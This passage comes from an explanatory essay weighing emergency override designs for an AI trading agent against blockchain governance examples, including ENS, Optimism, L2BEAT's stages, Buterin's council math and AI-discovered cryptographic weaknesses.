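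If the keyholders can only pause the agent, and the pause ends by itself, a thief with their keys can cause perhaps $1 million of disruption. A 2% chance of that adds $20,000, bringing the total to $1.57 million. Both calculations assume that the standing cost doesn't already include clients' fear of theft, since otherwise the danger would be counted twice. The power to stop the agent is nearly as useful in an emergency as the power to change it, and a thief gains far less from it.

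Designers can therefore let people pause a system with less delay. Cosmos' *Security properties* describes a bridge whose pausing council can act immediately. At a later stage, the security council's other actions are to wait longer than a Cosmos Hub vote takes, so that voters can override the council. By that standard, the trading firm's 48-hour timelock would be too short if its clients needed 72 hours to vote against an upgrade.

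The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) lets people use readable names in place of long blockchain addresses. Repairing its contracts requires a vote lasting at least nine days. ENS DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the service, considered giving a council "negative" powers, which would let it disable compromised parts of the system but not control the rest.

However, a power to stop can be as dangerous as a power to change if it can switch off a safeguard. *Stages update*, by L2BEAT, a group that rates layer-2 networks, describes such a danger at one of them, Optimism. Outsiders could use a proof system to challenge false reports of the network's balances, but the Optimism Foundation could switch that system off if it had bugs, as happened in August 2024. A dishonest foundation could have switched it off, bribed four of the 13 members of a separate security council to do nothing,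 submitted false balances and waited seven days. It could then have taken all the money in the network's bridge.

The equivalent for the trading firm would be a switch that suspends the agent's spending limit. Anyone who could use that switch and also control the agent could take the money. A guardian's pause should therefore halt trades but leave the limits on them in place.

### How far to trust the numbers

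Elem and Talmon describe the standing cost and the disruption as "structured thinking tools" and warn that designers can't measure either with much confidence. A modest error can change the answer. For example, the council would become the cheapest choice at 5% if the keyholders' standing cost were $1.2 million instead of $1.0 million.

The formula also assumes that the override works. If the keyholders saved nothing half the time, their expected cost at 5% would rise from $1.55 million to $2.55 million, again slightly above the cost of having no override. The formula leaves out other ways to limit a loss as well. After thieves took $197 million from Euler, a lending service with no immediate override, its team recovered funds through negotiation.

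A few very large incidents cause most of the losses, so averages are unreliable. Fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents in which an emergency power could have helped accounted for about 80% of the money lost. Elem and Talmon fit the losses to a power law, a pattern in which very large losses are much more common than under a bell curve, with an exponent of about 1.33. Under one common definition of the exponent, the average loss is finite but its variance is infinite, and halving the typical error in the average would take about 16 times as many incidents, compared with four times for ordinary data. Under another common definition, even the average is infinite.

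The fit is doubtful. Elem and Talmon support it with a statistical test that gave a p-value below 0.001, but in the usual form of that test, a p-value that low is evidence against the fit. Losses are concentrated in a few incidents whether or not the fit is right.

The trading agent can't lose more than the $50 million in its wallet, which limits its clients' losses but not the harm to other people. Suppose the agent also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage to outsiders. That adds $2 million to the expected cost of having no override, enough to make even the keyholders at 1% the less expensive option if they could prevent most of the damage. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it adds only $20,000. A few years' experience with such agents wouldn't be enough to tell which of these probabilities is right.

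Elem and Talmon estimate the standing cost partly from their tone scores for online posts, which run from −1 to 1:

standing cost = market value × discount × (1 − average tone)

If the standing cost is $1 million when opinion is neutral, the average tone of the posts about StakeWise's recovery of stolen tokens (0.21) would reduce it to $790,000, and the average for posts about the lending service Aave (−0.20) would raise it to $1.2 million.

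This is a weak measure of trust. The software scores words and features such as punctuation, so it may give a low score to a post that thanks validators for stopping a thief. People who stop trusting a project may sell their tokens without posting anything. The formula also implies that an override everyone praised would have no standing cost, although thieves could still steal its keys. In the general samples from Twitter, posts about recovering money had an average tone of 0.24, compared with −0.13 for posts about emergency pauses, so people may like getting money back more than the powers that make it possible.

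The firm can still use the formula to find which assumption its decision depends on. If the council is the best choice at every plausible probability of an incident, the firm doesn't need the exact figure. If the best choice changes at 1.7% and nobody can say whether the true figure is 1% or 3%, it makes sense for the firm to prefer an arrangement it can change later.

### Powers that expire

A project can keep an emergency power while it is learning and promise to give it up later. ENS did this after noticing that its treasury was growing while fewer token holders were delegating their votes. An attacker could have bought enough tokens to win a vote and take the treasury. In December 2023 the attack might have returned up to three times its cost, according to alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*.

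The proposal created a council of eight, any four of whom could cancel an approved proposal during the two days before it took effect. In ENS's timelock, the role that could cancel proposals could also add them, so the council got the role only through a small contract that could only cancel. Someone who took over the council could still cancel every proposal, including any to remove the council, so the contract let anyone end the council's power after two years.

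That date was 24 July 2026. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.45] [Social] Renewal of the Security Council* argued that the threat hadn't changed and that renewal required a new contract because the old one couldn't extend its own term. The Defiant's *ENS DAO votes to seat new security council weeks after founder blocked* reports that the new council needs five of its eight members to cancel a proposal, that it has a formal procedure for removing members, and that its power also expires after two years unless a vote extends it. The expiry made the token holders reconsider the arrangement, and they tightened it. But a fixed date can leave a treasury unprotected while voters argue about the replacement.

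Renewal can also become routine. Elem and Talmon point to Israel, which has repeatedly renewed a general state of emergency since 1948. They recommend that a pause power expire only after a project reaches security milestones, such as a mathematical proof that the code is correct or a long period in which rewards for finding bugs turn up nothing critical. This would avoid the problem at Balancer, where pause windows closed on schedule before anyone had found the flaw. However, whoever judges whether the project has reached a milestone could prolong the power by never being satisfied. Adding a final deadline would limit this.

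### Time to leave

An exit window lets an operator change a system but gives users time to leave first. It directly addresses Kydland and Prescott's problem, because the operator can't lock users in and then raise fees if they can withdraw their money before the increase.

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* uses exit windows to rate rollups, layer-2 networks that post enough data to Ethereum for outsiders to check their results.

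| Stage | Who can change the network | Time users must have to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators or another small group | No minimum |
| 1 | A council of at least eight members with a 75% majority, immediately; anyone else with upgrade powers, after a delay | 7 days, unless the council makes the change |
| 2 | Those with upgrade powers, after a delay; the council, immediately, but only for errors that the contracts themselves can detect | 30 days, even for changes approved by a vote |

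Few networks meet the higher standards. L2BEAT reviewed 136 projects in 2025, and only eight had reached Stage 1 when Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* appeared. IPTF, an Ethereum project that publishes designs for institutions, cites a 2025 analysis in which 86% of 129 layer-2 projects allowed immediate upgrades with no exit window. IPTF adds that an emergency exit offers little protection if the operator can remove it with an upgrade.

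A higher stage doesn't mean that the code is safe. L2BEAT warns that a team can easily launch a very unsafe Stage 2 network, for instance with contracts that nobody has properly audited. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, works out when each stage is the safest choice. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, assumes that each council member has an independent 10% chance of "breaking", by losing a key or signing something false. If p is the chance that the network's proof system fails, the chance that the whole network fails is:

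- Stage 0, where four of seven members can overrule the proof system: about 0.27%, whatever p is.
- Stage 1, where it takes six of eight: about 0.038p + 0.00002. The first term is the chance that the proof system fails while too many members are broken to correct it. The second is the chance that six broken members force through a false result.
- Stage 2, where the council has no say: p.

With these figures, Stage 0 is safest if p is above about 7%, and Stage 2 is safest only if p is below about 1 in 41,000. Stage 1 is safest in between, which is a strong argument for keeping a council until the code is extremely reliable.

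The result depends heavily on the assumption that members fail independently. If there were also a 1% chance that one attacker compromised all of them together, Stage 2 would become safer once p fell below about 1%. Buterin acknowledges that members can collude or fall to the same attack. He concludes that networks should start at Stage 1 or higher, but shouldn't rush to Stage 2 at the expense of improving their proof systems. To deal with slow councils, he suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two. This is another example of sharing the power to stop a system more widely than the power to change it.

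The trading firm could give its clients 30 days to leave before it changed the model or the fee, and keep the power to pause in an emergency. The notice would help clients only if they could withdraw something of value. If the agent had spent half the money on a token that nobody wanted to buy, the first clients to leave might take the ether and stablecoins, leaving the rest with the token.

L2BEAT's reasoning about a related delay suggests how to choose the length. Outsiders need time to challenge a false report of a network's balances, and the traditional minimum was seven days. That allowed six days for Ethereum's community to organise a fork if most validators were blocking the challenge, and one for the challenge itself. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* (2026) reduced the minimum to five days for Stage 1 networks, because their users already accept more likely dangers, such as a council that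 can upgrade immediately. The trading firm could similarly set its delay by adding up the time its slowest clients need to hear about a change, have someone read the code, and withdraw.

### Councils with narrow mandates

The ENS council can cancel a proposal but can't repair anything. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* advises against limiting Arbitrum's council to a similar veto. A council with only a veto couldn't have installed the temporary code that recovered ether after the Kelp DAO theft. But a council that can install code is a much better target for thieves.

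Any council also depends on its members staying available. In late 2025 L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed that a Stage 1 network's guarantees should hold even if its council became permanently inactive. At Starknet, for example, three of the council's 12 members could in principle take over if the usual operator failed, but they would need substantial computing equipment and might not be able to start in time. A counterproposal kept the goal but placed it in Stage 2. An agent that can outlive its owner needs to pass a similar test. If clients can withdraw only when a council member signs, their money may be stuck once the members are no longer available.

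Another compromise is to make the most important promises permanent and leave the rest adjustable. IPTF describes contracts with certain guarantees that no administrator or vote can remove. The trading firm could put its clients' money and their right to withdraw in an immutable contract, and keep the agent's trading rules in an upgradeable one. The immutable contract would have to enforce a spending limit, or a malicious upgrade could spend everything before the clients withdrew. The clients would get a promise that the firm couldn't break, and the firm could still replace a model that had learned to trust a scam.

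This arrangement, together with a pause that ends by itself, seems best for the trading firm. It wouldn't suit systems where the money and the rules are hard to separate, or where users need a guarantee that a program will never change. Users of those systems have to accept the dangers of fixed code.

### Old code and better attackers

Immutable code stays the same while attackers improve. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter predicting more numerous and more complicated cyberattacks. The signers also argued that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Owners of immutable contracts face the new attacks but can't make the repairs, so the most a warning can do is give their users time to leave.

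Recent figures for bridges are at least consistent with this. Ahmadvand and colleagues counted no attacks through code bugs in 2025 but 15 in the first seven months of 2026. AI may have contributed to the rise, but the count can't establish that, and there were already 13 such attacks in 2022. Developers of new contracts can use the same AI tools to find flaws before deployment, so the added risk is greatest for code that can no longer be changed.

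AI has also found weaknesses in the mathematics that such code relies on. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed, so any contract that relies on an affected algorithm has been vulnerable since its author deployed it. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

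Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named the encryption algorithms in which their models found flaws. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic curves, and that the companies' statement doesn't specify whether these are affected. Ethereum's ordinary signatures also rely on elliptic curves.

An attacker who broke those signatures could work out an agent's private key from its public one. Sealing the key in a TEE wouldn't help, because the attacker wouldn't need to touch the chip. A company can respond by installing software that uses a different algorithm. But if the trading firm's immutable wallet contained its own code for checking elliptic-curve signatures, it would keep accepting forged orders as long as it held any money.

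The firm could reduce this danger by having the wallet recognise the agent's Ethereum account and leave the signature check to the network. If Ethereum later adopted a new kind of signature and let accounts keep their addresses, the agent could switch to the new signature without any change to the wallet. The wallet's safety would then depend on Ethereum's developers and validators adopting the new signature in time.

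Permanently committing to a newer algorithm is also risky. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No system in use was affected, but an immutable contract that accepted only HAWK signatures could not have switched to another scheme.

As attacks improve, the cheapest option also changes. In the example where the agent loses $20 million an hour, having no override was cheapest as long as the yearly chance of an incident stayed below about 1.7%. Suppose that chance starts at 1% and grows by half each year. In the third year it reaches 2.25%, and a council would be cheaper. In the fifth it passes 5%, and a few keyholders would be cheaper still. But if the firm made the wallet immutable in the first year, when that was the cheapest choice, it can't add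 either one.
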